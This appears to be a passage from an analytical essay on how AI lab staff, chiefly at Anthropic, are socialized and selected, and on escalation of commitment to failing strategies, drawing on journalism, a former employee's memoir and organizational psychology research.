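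Two accounts by journalists are more recent. The Washington Post's November 2026 report drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes it at length. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated a report by The Information about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The people journalists interview are not a random sample of staff, and some of them spoke anonymously.

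The table matches practices from these accounts to the tactics they most resemble. The matches are interpretations, because Anthropic may have adopted these practices for reasons other than shaping newcomers.

| Practice | Nearest tactic | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about values | Investiture, since the company can affirm the values it selected for | Former employees and an archived careers page, according to Slashdot |
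| The chief executive's essays, memos and talks | Collective, although longer-serving staff hear them too | People familiar with the company, according to Slashdot and 凤凰网 |
| Norms voiced at lunch and in chat channels | Serial | Vendrov alone, from memory |
| Security briefings and confidentiality | No close match; they limit contact with outsiders | Vendrov alone, from memory |
| Being told to work longer hours | Informal, with some divestiture | Vendrov alone, partly from a journal |

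### Before the first day

According to Slashdot's extracts from the Post, one hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that Anthropic's culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was presumably joking, but the joke makes little sense unless the interview covered more than competence. Like the computer firm's supervisors, interviewers who ask about values are choosing people who will need less shaping later. They are also telling candidates which values the company cares about, so socialization starts at the interview.

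Vendrov was unsure about joining and leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. Then a co-founder invited him for a chat. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment.

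This happened before he had a job to justify or any shares to protect. The co-founder changed Vendrov's mind, or at least his plans, with a claim about private conversations that Vendrov could not check. He may well have learned something true from the claim, but he also learned that people at Anthropic knew things he did not, which would be a reason to defer to them in later arguments. A recruiter then asked him to pledge most of his equity to charity, and he was not sure whether the offer depended on his agreeing.

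A co-founder of a forty-person company can have this sort of conversation with the next few recruits, but couldn't have it with thousands. Anthropic's leaders now reach most newcomers through writing and speeches.

### What the chief executive tells everyone

Amodei leads the staff through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. Employees jokingly call the talks "Dario Vision Quests". In them, according to 凤凰网, he opens a sprawling document and speaks at length about AI, politics, war and human society. Fortune reports that he spends up to 40 percent of his time making sure the company's culture is good.

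If Ruth worked at Anthropic, these talks would probably not persuade her that AI is safe. In a 2022 memo that later appeared in court records, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Ruth's initial estimate was 20 percent, so her chief executive would have been at least as worried as her.

The talks might do more to change her role beliefs. The Post reports that people inside Anthropic treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The first belief supports the usual defence of a safety-minded lab, that somebody else would build the technology anyway. An employee who left in 2026 described a pervasive attitude that Anthropic should gain more power because it would use that power responsibly. Someone who accepted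 all of this would have a reason to approve of almost anything that kept Anthropic ahead, even if she was very frightened of AI.

These beliefs might be correct, and staff may have held them before they joined. But when everyone hears the same case from the same person twice a month, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, Ruth's 999 colleagues each had an equal influence on her. If most of them got their opinions on strategy from Amodei's memos, she would mostly be hearing his opinion repeated.

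### Lunch, doubts and lost arguments

Vendrov recalls a colleague saying at lunch, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity. A teammate answered that some people were there because they thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the subject changed. A newcomer at that table would have learned, without anyone being told off, that people found it easier to admit to worrying about x-risk than to wanting to build cool technology.

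Staff also enforced a norm of frugality. One evening the company brought in a sushi chef, and the next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. All organizations do something similar, so this is weak evidence of indoctrination. Many critics of AI labs would also welcome this norm.

By November 2022 Vendrov was losing motivation. He had been told that he could help set the company's strategy for beneficial uses of AI, but others had already made most of the decisions, and to raise revenue the company was pursuing tasks such as automating customer support. He also did not see how its approach to making models safe would work for much more powerful ones. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he "swallowed" his doubts and told himself to be more open-minded. In mid-December he still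 felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments. He decided that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

Losing an argument to a clever colleague is some evidence that the colleague is right, but it is easy to give it too much weight. Suppose Vendrov thought there was a 30 percent chance that the company's approach was sound. A colleague who knew the case for it well would beat him 95 percent of the time if the approach was sound, and 80 percent of the time if it was not. Losing one argument should raise his estimate to 34 percent. If he lost five and counted each as separate evidence, he would reach 50 percent. But if all five colleagues had learned the same case from the same memos, the later losses would add almost no evidence, and his estimate should stay close to 34 percent.

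People can make this kind of mistake without dissonance, a financial interest or pressure to conform. It would feel like learning, because they make it while listening to good arguments with an open mind. Vendrov's memoir shows how a newcomer can stop trusting his own judgement before he has changed his mind. It doesn't show that Vendrov made the mistake himself, since he still had his doubts after losing the arguments.

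### Secrecy and long hours

A newcomer can check what she hears at work by discussing it with people elsewhere, but secrecy makes this harder. Vendrov remembers an FBI agent telling a company-wide meeting at Anthropic that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. Another time, when he could not sleep, he called two outsiders to discuss his fears about what Anthropic was building. He considered reporting one of the calls to the company's security staff, although he could not recall sharing anything confidential. Labs have good reasons to protect their models from spies, but the same precautions can make an ordinary conversation with a sceptical outsider feel like a security risk.

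Long hours can have a similar effect. When Vendrov told his manager that he was not getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours to fit them in alongside what the company needed. If Ruth sleeps eight hours a night and goes from 40 to 60 hours of work a week, work will take up 54 percent of her waking time instead of 36 percent. She will see more of her colleagues and less of everybody else. If she also lives with colleagues or sees them at weekends, she will hear few other views even in her time off. Nolan says that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They may have known the same people and read the same writers before they joined, so some of their shared views probably came from that movement and not from the company.

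These accounts of Anthropic do not show what newcomers experience at Google DeepMind or at OpenAI today, but there is some evidence about the team Amodei led at OpenAI before 2021. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI encouraged employees to share their research publicly, while Amodei pushed for reviews of information that might be dangerous to release. He made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private, and he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. Before OpenAI had begun training GPT-3, his safety team feared that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, and at one point this fear held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

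GPT-3 came nowhere near that level. The team may have been sensibly cautious about something nobody could predict, but the episode suggests that close colleagues can make each other more worried as well as less. Several former employees told Nolan that Amodei and six others left to found Anthropic mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. So they had worked at the lab for years without coming to trust its leaders. But they did not conclude that nobody should build such models, and Anthropic went on to build them.

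### When the company outgrows its culture

Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports that Amodei is concerned that Anthropic's new hires are not there for its mission. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

This is weak evidence about how well the interviews and talks work, because Amodei may have high standards. But he would have less reason to worry about why people had joined if the interviews and talks reliably gave newcomers the company's beliefs. He may be comparing the new staff with the first few dozen, most of whom already believed AI was dangerous when they joined.

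## Do employees' values change, or were they hired for having them?

Anthropic's early employees mostly brought their worry about AI with them, and people may bring other opinions to a lab too, such as trust in its leaders. Outsiders who notice that trust often assume that working there produced it.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described in 1987 how an organization can fill up with like-minded people without changing any of them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues summarise his account in three steps in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. People are drawn to organizations that suit them (attraction), organizations hire applicants who suit them (selection), and employees who don't fit leave (attrition).

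Suppose Ruth had three friends at her old nonprofit. One thinks AI labs should not exist and never applies to one. Another applies, but the interviewers decide he does not share the lab's values. The third gets a job, finds that she distrusts the management, and resigns within a year. Ruth distrusts it less and stays. A journalist who visits the lab two years later will meet only Ruth and may conclude that the lab makes people trusting, although none of the four have changed their minds. By then Ruth may be interviewing applicants herself, and she will probably like the ones who think as she does.

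### Splitting the gap into three parts

Suppose that AI researchers outside Ruth's lab rate their trust in its management at 40 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The lab hires 100 people. Before they apply, 80 of them rate their trust at 55 and the other 20 rate it at 30, so the average is 50. Over the next two years, the job raises each hire's trust by 4 points, to 59 or 34, and the average rises to 54. The 20 doubters then resign, and the average among the 80 who remain is 59.

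The gap between staff and outsiders is now 19 points. Of those, 10 existed before anyone started work, 4 came from staff changing on the job, and 5 came from doubters leaving. The table compares Ruth's lab with two others that reached the same gap in different ways.

| | Ruth's lab | A lab that hires only believers | A lab that converts everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average trust | 40 | 40 | 40 |
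| Difference at entry | +10 | +19 | 0 |
| Change after entry | +4 | 0 | +19 |
| Departure of doubters | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Current staff's average trust | 59 | 59 | 59 |

A survey of current staff would give an average of 59 at all three labs, so it could not distinguish a lab that has changed nobody's values from one that has changed everybody's.

Surveying staff twice helps, but only if researchers follow the same people. If they compared the first answers of all 100 recruits with the later answers of the 80 who stayed, trust at Ruth's lab would seem to have risen by 9 points instead of 4. Comparing the 80 with their own earlier answers gives the right figure here because everyone's trust rose by the same amount. If trust had not changed among the 20 doubters who left and had risen by 5 points among the others, a study of those who stayed would find a rise of 5, although the average across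 all 100 recruits was 4. Researchers also need to survey the outsiders again, in case their trust has risen by as much.

### Police recruits and students

Bardi and colleagues tried to separate the values people had on entry from later changes in those values. Values here are broad goals that people rank by importance. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, conformity, self-direction (thinking and acting independently), benevolence (concern for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

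Bardi and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 81 recruits to an English police force in their second week of training. The recruits had taken an oath and received uniforms, but had not yet worked with serving officers. Nine months later, after they had gone out with experienced officers and made arrests, 39 of them filled it in again. The study compared them with 912 British people of similar ages.

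The recruits already valued conformity and power more than the public did, and self-direction less. Nine months of police work did not make them more distinctive. Being a recruit accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in these three values at the start and 5 percent at the end. (The paper labels these figures *d*, but they match its test statistics only as shares of variation.)

With only 39 people, the study was likely to detect a change of half a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one. An average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. The recruits' average rating of security hardly changed, but their early ratings had almost no correlation (0.12) with their later ones. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work made security matter more to some recruits and less to others. A lab could similarly make some of its staff more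 trusting and others more suspicious.

The second study followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university from the start of their first year to the start of their third. At the start, the business students valued power more than the psychology students did, and benevolence and universalism less. None of these values changed significantly in either group.

Students' values might already have changed by the first month of a course, so Bardi and colleagues also surveyed 107 people 8 to 11 months before they would start. These people were fairly or completely sure they wanted to study one of the two subjects. Prospective business students already rated power 1.29 points higher than prospective psychology students did, on a nine-point scale. Each group's values were also close to those of first-years in the same subject, so there was no sign that post-decision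 dissonance had strengthened the values that suited their choice. But the prospective students and the first-years were different people, and most of the prospective students had nearly made up their minds, so the study could not detect changes that happened while they were still choosing.

Some students' values did change in ways that fitted their plans. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. Expecting to become managers might have made them value power more, or they might have considered management because they had already come to value power more.

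### When more of life changes

The third group were 151 Polish migrants who answered surveys within three months of arriving in Britain and again 9 and 18 months later. On arrival their values already differed from those of people in Poland, mostly in the direction of British values. Their values then became more like those of British people. The difference between the migrants and British people accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the ten values at first, 26 percent after nine months and 16 percent after 18.

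Bardi and colleagues think the migrants changed more than the police recruits because more of their lives had changed. A recruit who values independence can express it in hobbies or among old friends, but a migrant has a new job, home, language and social circle all at once.

However, only two individual values changed significantly. Self-direction rose past the British average and ended further from it than it had started. Power also became more important to the migrants, but they had arrived valuing it less than people in either Britain or Poland, so the rise brought them closer to both averages. They could have been returning to normal after the upheaval of moving. The study also had no comparison group of Poles who stayed at home during those 18 months.

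If the explanation is right, two people could join the same lab and change by different amounts. Ruth might move to San Francisco, work 60 hours a week and share a house with colleagues. Her experience would be closer to migration than to police training. A colleague who already lived there and kept her old friends would have more places to express the values she had before she joined.

### New employees who cared less about others

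Other researchers have found that values can change soon after people start work. Mulla and Krishnan (2022), in *Impact of employment on newcomer's values*, surveyed recruits at three Indian companies, starting within about three days of their first day. At all three companies, self-transcendence, which combines benevolence and universalism, became less important to recruits relative to their other values.

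| Company | People measured twice | Time between surveys | Average self-transcendence | Fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | 224 | 1 month | 0.34, then 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Bank | 59 | 18 months | 0.34, then 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Car maker | 100 | 7 months | 0.15, then 0.10 | 0.28 |

(The last column divides each fall by the spread of the first scores. The car maker's recruits filled in a different questionnaire, so their raw scores are not comparable with the others'.)

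The engineering recruits had spent the month mostly in classrooms, learning about the company's business and hearing senior managers talk about their experiences. By the end they also cared more about power and pleasure. These changes were small to moderate, but larger than one would expect if adults' values hardly changed in a new job.

None of the three companies had a comparison group, so graduates who didn't join them might have changed as much. Mulla and Krishnan point out that Indian parents often pay for their children's education and help choose their careers, so a first job suddenly makes graduates more independent. That would fit Bardi and colleagues' idea that people's values change more when more of their life changes, though growing up might also explain part of it. A 24-year-old leaving home has more to adjust to than Ruth, who has already had a career.

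Attrition complicates such studies, as it did at the bank. Of its 160 recruits, 77 had left by the second survey. They had cared more about novelty and independence than those who stayed, and less about security, conformity and tradition, so their departure made the remaining staff more conservative on average. But the 59 who stayed and answered again had themselves become less conservative. A survey of current staff would have shown only the net result of these two opposing changes.

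Nine of the ten values at the bank also had a lower average in the second survey. This is odd because the scores are relative, so a fall in some values should mean a rise in others. The questionnaire had a few items outside the ten, which would have to account for the rise. The first survey was on paper with a researcher in the room, and the second was online. Some of the change may come from how people answered rather than what they cared about, so the 0.50 deserves less weight than the smaller figures.

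At the car maker, where Mulla and Krishnan also surveyed the managers, the recruits' values were no closer to their managers' after seven months. They should have moved closer if the recruits were simply absorbing their employer's values. The exceptions were recruits whose managers appealed to shared goals and higher motives instead of relying on rewards. These recruits did come to resemble their managers more, and showed more concern for others than their first answers would have predicted. Disappointment may explain some of the other changes in values. Recruits whose concern for others had fallen described 15 bad career experiences, such as a company assigning people to departments at random, compared with 5 among those whose concern had risen.

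*Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values* (Choi and Chung, 2017), an American study, followed the same people over time to see who took jobs in public schools. What people wanted from work did little to predict who took these jobs, but after they started work, they came to care more about pay and job security. This suggests that people don't always choose employers who share their values. The change may have had little to do with persuasion, because people who have begun paying rent have good reasons to care more about a steady income.

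In an earlier attempt to cover the whole process, Cable and Parsons (2001) surveyed students from before they began looking for jobs until 18 months after graduation. Bardi and colleagues report that new employees' preferences, for example about attention to detail, moved closer to the organization's culture if colleagues supported them and they knew what they had to do to advance. This doesn't show that employers caused the change, because people who were already warming to a company may have received more support from its staff. The preferences were also narrower than Schwartz's ten values, so someone could learn to care about detail without changing what she wants from life.

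### Foremen and union stewards

The clearest evidence that a job can change people's opinions concerns opinions closely tied to the job. In 1951 the psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 workers at an American appliance manufacturer about the company and their union. Over the following year the company made 23 of them foremen, and their fellow workers elected 35 others as union stewards. Lieberman surveyed both groups again in late 1952 and compared them with workers who had started with similar backgrounds and opinions but stayed in the same role.

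The new foremen had become more favourable to management and more critical of the union, while the new stewards had become more favourable to the union. Opinions changed more among the foremen, whose working lives had also changed more. They had moved into management full time, whereas the stewards did union work alongside their ordinary jobs.

A recession then forced the company to return some of the foremen to the shop floor. When Lieberman surveyed the men again in 1954, those who had been demoted had largely gone back to the opinions they held before their promotion, while those who were still foremen had kept their new ones. This is hard to explain by selection. If the company had promoted men who were already becoming loyal to it, they should have stayed loyal after their demotion.

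However, only eight foremen were demoted, and they had reasons to resent the company for it. A promotion also changes a person's interests, not only her colleagues. Foremen no longer benefited from the union's victories, and might have come to see its demands as a nuisance because they had to deal with them. Lieberman's study shows that opinions can change with a person's role, but not whether dissonance, new colleagues or self-interest is responsible.

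Engineering students also contrast with the psychology and business students. Bardi and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which engineering students began university with much the same attitudes as arts and social science students, but came to favour harsher treatment of criminals as their studies went on. Bardi and colleagues suggest that attitudes might change more easily than values because an attitude is about a particular thing, such as a union or the death penalty, while a value such as benevolence is connected to many of a person's other beliefs. Changing a value would therefore disturb more of those beliefs. They acknowledge that nobody had directly compared how far attitudes and values change, and the studies described here are a poor substitute for that comparison because they used such different people and questionnaires.

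Even opinions closely tied to an employer do not always come from it. In a 2005 article, the political scientist Liesbet Hooghe used surveys of senior European Commission officials from 1996 and 2002 to study why they supported giving authority to European institutions. Their support was fairly strong, but Hooghe attributed it more to their experiences in their own countries, such as work in a national ministry, loyalty to a political party or the way their country divides power, than to their time in the Commission. This was despite the Commission seeming an ideal place for socialization, since many officials spend decades there and its purpose is to promote European integration.

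Hooghe did not survey the officials before they joined, so she had to infer the Commission's influence by comparing people with different careers. Officials who disliked its aims may have left before they became senior, and any influence in the first year would be hard to detect because everyone she surveyed had been there much longer. Still, her results suggest that the officials' support for integration mostly formed before they joined the Commission.

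### The same values and a different conclusion

Ruth may care about humanity as much after two years at the lab as she did on her first day. The police and student studies suggest she will, although universalism fell by about 0.2 standard deviations among the Indian engineers. Her trust in management is more like the opinions the foremen changed. It concerns particular people whom she sees every week, and her new job gives her a reason to hope they are trustworthy.

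A change in trust alone could reverse her opinion of the lab, even if she cares about catastrophe exactly as much as before. Suppose she thinks the lab's lead over its competitors would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if its managers keep their safety promises, and raise it by 3 points if they break them. On her first day, she thinks the managers are 50 percent likely to keep their promises. The lead would then raise the chance of catastrophe by half a point on average (3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5), so she should want the lab to fall behind. Two years later, she thinks they are 70 percent likely to keep them. The lead would now lower the chance by half a point (2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3), so she should want the lab to win.

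Employees hired for their values can still change their minds about how to act on them. A survey could show that people chosen for their concern about AI risk still care deeply years later, even if their view of what should be done about it has moved towards the company's. The more concerned they are, the more weight they will give to a mistaken belief that helping the lab reduces the risk.

Broad questions can also hide the change. If Ruth rates how important it is to protect humanity on a questionnaire, she will give the same answer whether she thinks that means slowing the labs down or helping her own lab stay ahead.

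### A survey that starts before the offer

Repeated surveys of the same people, starting before a lab offers them a job, would answer most of this question. Researchers would ask applicants what they value, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how far they trust the lab's managers. They would ask again when applicants accept or decline an offer, after six months, and then every year, including people who had left the lab. The best comparison group would be people who turned down an offer, since the lab wanted them too. Those people would differ from recruits in how much they liked the lab at the start, so researchers would need to compare how much each group's opinions changed as well as their final opinions.

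The survey would need about 390 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between them, or 64 in each for a difference of *d* = 0.5. If people dropped out as they did at the Indian bank, where 59 of the original 160 answered the second survey, researchers would have to start with more than 1,000 in each group to detect the smaller difference. A company of Anthropic's size hires enough people over a few years, but too few may turn down its offers. A survey of a single safety team could detect only a very large change.

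An independent organization would also need to keep the answers secret from the lab. Suppose an applicant whose trust is really 50 says 60 because she wants the job. If two years at the lab raise her trust to 54 and she then answers honestly, the survey will record a 6-point fall instead of a 4-point rise. Staff who exaggerate their trust to please a manager would create the opposite error.

No frontier AI lab is known to have published a survey of this kind. A lab that started one now could learn about its future recruits but could not measure what its current staff believed before they applied. Their memories would be a poor substitute, as Wells and Iyengar found with students.

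## When do people persist with a failing strategy, and have AI labs done so?

If the lab's strategy is failing, the people Ruth has come to trust may be among the last to notice, even though they see its results before anyone outside does. They either chose the strategy or have spent years carrying it out. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that people in this position may invest more in a failing strategy to put off admitting that they chose badly.

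### Staw's investment task

Barry Staw, who also studied the ROTC cadets, tested this idea in 1976 with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each student played a financial officer at a fictional company that had $10 million to invest in either its consumer or its industrial division. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another officer had chosen it. They then saw figures for the next five years that showed either the funded division recovering while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

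Dhanda and colleagues gave the same task to 400 Americans online. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants allocated, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| | 1976: own choice | 1976: another officer's choice | Replication: own choice | Replication: another officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | $9.18 million | $8.35 million | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
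| Bad results | $13.07 million | $9.43 million | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Staw's students gave the most money to failing divisions that they had chosen themselves. After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave $3.64 million more on average than those who hadn't, but after good results they gave only $0.83 million more. Staw called this self-justification. It is closely related to dissonance reduction, except that people defend their first decision by spending more money as well as by changing their opinion.

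In the replication, people again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves (*d* = 0.41). But they gave less to failing divisions than to successful ones (*d* = 0.53), the opposite of what Staw found. Responsibility for the first choice did not matter more after a failure than after a success, either. Even people who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half of the new money, so they were withdrawing from it, though less sharply than people who had no part in the first decision.

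Other researchers have also had trouble finding the effect. Singer and Singer (1986) used the condition in which Staw's students had escalated most, and found that people either cut the failing division's money or split the sum about equally. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists two more attempts. In the 2021 attempt, 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. The atlas lists the 2022 result as mixed.

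### Justifying a choice or still believing in it

The effect of responsibility, the part of Staw's result that did replicate, has the same weakness as Brehm's experiment with household goods. People who choose a division usually pick the one they think is better, while people who inherit another officer's choice will often have preferred the other division. Suppose everyone gives $12 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other. Those who chose for themselves will give their division $12 million. Those who inherited a choice will agree with it about half the time, so they will give the inherited division $10 million on average. The $2 million difference would look like an effect of responsibility even if nobody was trying to justify an earlier decision.

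The psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues made this argument in 2009, and found that people's initial preferences fully accounted for the effect of responsibility in their experiments. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that preferences had only a small effect, too small to explain the effect of responsibility, as Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer report in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023). The meta-analysis also found no more escalation in studies where people had really made the first decision than in studies that only assigned it to them. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the responsibility explanation, because real responsibility should have a larger effect.

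They tested both explanations with a version of poker played for small amounts of real money. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds against a computer. They could pay to reveal another card, at a price that rose from 10 points to 160, or quit and keep their remaining points. In half of the rounds, the computer had already made the first bets for them. Players were more likely to keep betting when they had made the earlier bets themselves. In two further experiments, liking the earlier bet also made people more likely to continue, but responsibility for it still had an effect.

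The poker players who were responsible for the earlier bets were more likely to stay in bad rounds, while those who were not responsible were more likely to quit good ones. A newcomer who wants to abandon a lab's strategy may therefore be wrong. She has less to defend than the lab's leaders, but she may give up too easily on a strategy she did not choose.

### Money spent, losses and the last mile

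Staw's task does not separate self-justification from a simpler reluctance to waste money already spent. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect of sunk costs by giving discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 attended an average of 4.1 of the five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. Everyone had chosen to buy a ticket, so responsibility for the decision cannot explain the difference. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half of the season.

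In later experiments, Arkes found that people dislike waste enough to make choices against their own interests. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of these experiments and confirmed the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as the most important reason for their choice.

When people have spent a lot on a project, it also tends to be nearly finished, and that may be why they keep going. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Ting separated the effects of spending and progress and found that people became more willing to continue, and valued the goal more, as they approached it. With progress held constant, people who had spent more were less willing to continue. This explanation is hard to apply to an AI lab because nobody knows how close a lab is to the kind of AI it is trying to build. But if its leaders think that AI is two years away,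 they may find it harder to stop than they would have when it seemed twenty years away.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Someone who has lost $8 million might have a choice between accepting the loss and gambling another $8 million on an even chance of winning everything back. The average loss is $8 million either way, but many people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. In the last of their poker experiments, Doerflinger and colleagues found that people bet more when results were described as losses rather than gains. Earlier evidence was mixed and came only from imaginary decisions.

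Gilad Feldman and Kin Fai Ellick Wong argued in 2018 that the wording of the options also matters, because bad news makes people want to do something, whatever it is. Across four experiments, people were more likely to continue with a failing course when continuing was described as taking action and stopping as doing nothing than when the descriptions were reversed (*d* = 0.37). AI labs usually describe training and releasing models as action and pausing as inaction.

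### Basketball players and bad loans

In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang looked for escalation in American professional basketball, where teams take turns to pick new players in an annual draft. Early picks are scarce, and a team can't get one back if the player disappoints. Among players with similar scoring, defence and injuries, a player got up to 23 fewer minutes of playing time over his second season for each place further down the draft, and early picks also had longer careers.

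Coaches might have good reasons to favour early picks, though. Scouts notice things that statistics miss, so an early pick who has a poor first season may still be more promising than a later pick with the same record. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the question in 1999, allowing for such explanations. They still found escalation, but it was smaller and the statistical evidence was weaker. In 2015 Daniel Leeds, Michael Leeds and Akira Motomura compared players picked just before and just after important cut-offs in the draft, such as the end of the first round, and found no sign that the earlier picks got extra playing time.

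A 1997 study of banks came closer to the situation of a company's leaders. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior managers left, their banks later set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Self-justification would explain this, because new managers didn't make the loans and have no need to believe that the borrowers will pay. But new managers also benefit from declaring all the losses right away, when they can blame their predecessors and make their own later results look good. The study shows that bad loans stay on the books longer under the people who made them, but not whether those people were deceiving themselves.

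### What helps people stop

The bank study suggests that someone other than the person who made the original decision should decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. They found no support for another common suggestion, reducing the risk that the project will fail. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have other drawbacks. An AI lab would also have trouble finding suitable outsiders, because few know enough to judge its research and many of those few work for its competitors.

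An easier remedy is to set the conditions for stopping in advance. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people put less money into a losing product when they had first set a minimum target and agreed to reconsider if they missed it. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018), Sleesman advises comparing the current course with a particular alternative instead of with quitting. Ruth's superiors might ask whether to train the next model or spend the same money on testing the current one, which is an easier question to face than whether to give up.

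Leaders may also persist because other people admire them for it. In a Harvard dissertation, Umphres (2020) reports experiments in which 2,754 American adults rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they increased their commitment after an earlier investment. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A chief executive who abandons a strategy after five years may therefore look weak to staff and investors even if the decision is right.

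### When persistence is the right choice

Persistence is easy to mistake for escalation after the fact. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, summarize a 1981 article in which Staw asked whether people really tend to escalate or observers just apply that label to decisions that turned out badly. Every company that succeeded after a difficult third year also continued despite bad news. For this reason, Desai and Chulkov distinguish rational from irrational escalation in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a meta-analysis of research on computer projects that overran.

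One rational reason to persist is to learn more before deciding. Suppose a company has spent $40 million on a project with a 30 percent chance of working. A $10 million trial would show whether it works. Finishing the project would then cost another $60 million and bring in $150 million if it works. Committing now to both the trial and completion would lose $25 million on average (0.3 × 150 − 70). Paying for the trial, and finishing only if it succeeds, would gain $17 million on average (0.3 × 90 − 10). Neither calculation includes the $40 million already spent. The company should pay for the trial despite the poor odds, but only if it will stop when the trial fails. If it would finish the project anyway, it would lose $25 million on average.

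Competition provides another motive to persist. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by building more powerful models, and each take off 1 point through safety research. The total is 5 percent. If one lab stops, the other four take over most of its customers and staff, and add back 1.5 of the 2 points it was adding. The 1-point reduction from its safety research is lost. The total rises to 5.5 percent, so the lab would have been right to continue, even though the chance would be zero if all five stopped.

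That conclusion depends almost entirely on how much of the lab's work its rivals would replace. If they replaced none of it, stopping would lower the total to 4 percent. With these numbers, a lab should stop if its rivals would replace less than half of the danger it adds, and continue if they would replace more. Nobody has measured the real proportion, so leaders who want to continue can easily assume it is three-quarters, and critics who want them to stop can assume it is a quarter.

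### Four tests

No single fact can separate escalation from reasonable persistence, but the research suggests four questions to ask about a particular case.

| Test | Answer that points to escalation | Innocent explanation for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was there negative feedback? | Results fell short of what the strategy's authors had predicted | Every strategy has setbacks, and the alternatives may have got worse too |
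| Do those responsible persist more than newcomers? | New leaders abandon what the old ones defended | The old leaders know more, or the new ones want to blame them |
| Did the criteria for stopping move? | The limits loosened as the organization approached them | The original limits were badly designed |
| Would an uninvolved judge go on? | Someone with the same information and no past to defend would stop | The judge may undervalue something she did not build |

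### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic expressed doubt in its early documents about making AI more capable. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

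In the same essay, Anthropic said it built large models because some dangers might appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers had to work with models at or near the frontier. A year later, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its competitors on most of the common tests. The company had earlier held back a model to avoid encouraging a race, and was now advertising one as the best available.

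Some outsiders thought this broke a promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by someone who had pushed for changes to Anthropic's policy, describes asking many Anthropic employees about what the commenter had understood as a promise not to advance AI capabilities. According to the commenter, many denied that the company had broken any such promise and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike those vague assurances, was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

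Anthropic first released that policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company had to have in place at each level. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This was the kind of stopping rule Simonson and Staw had tested, set before anyone knew when it would apply.

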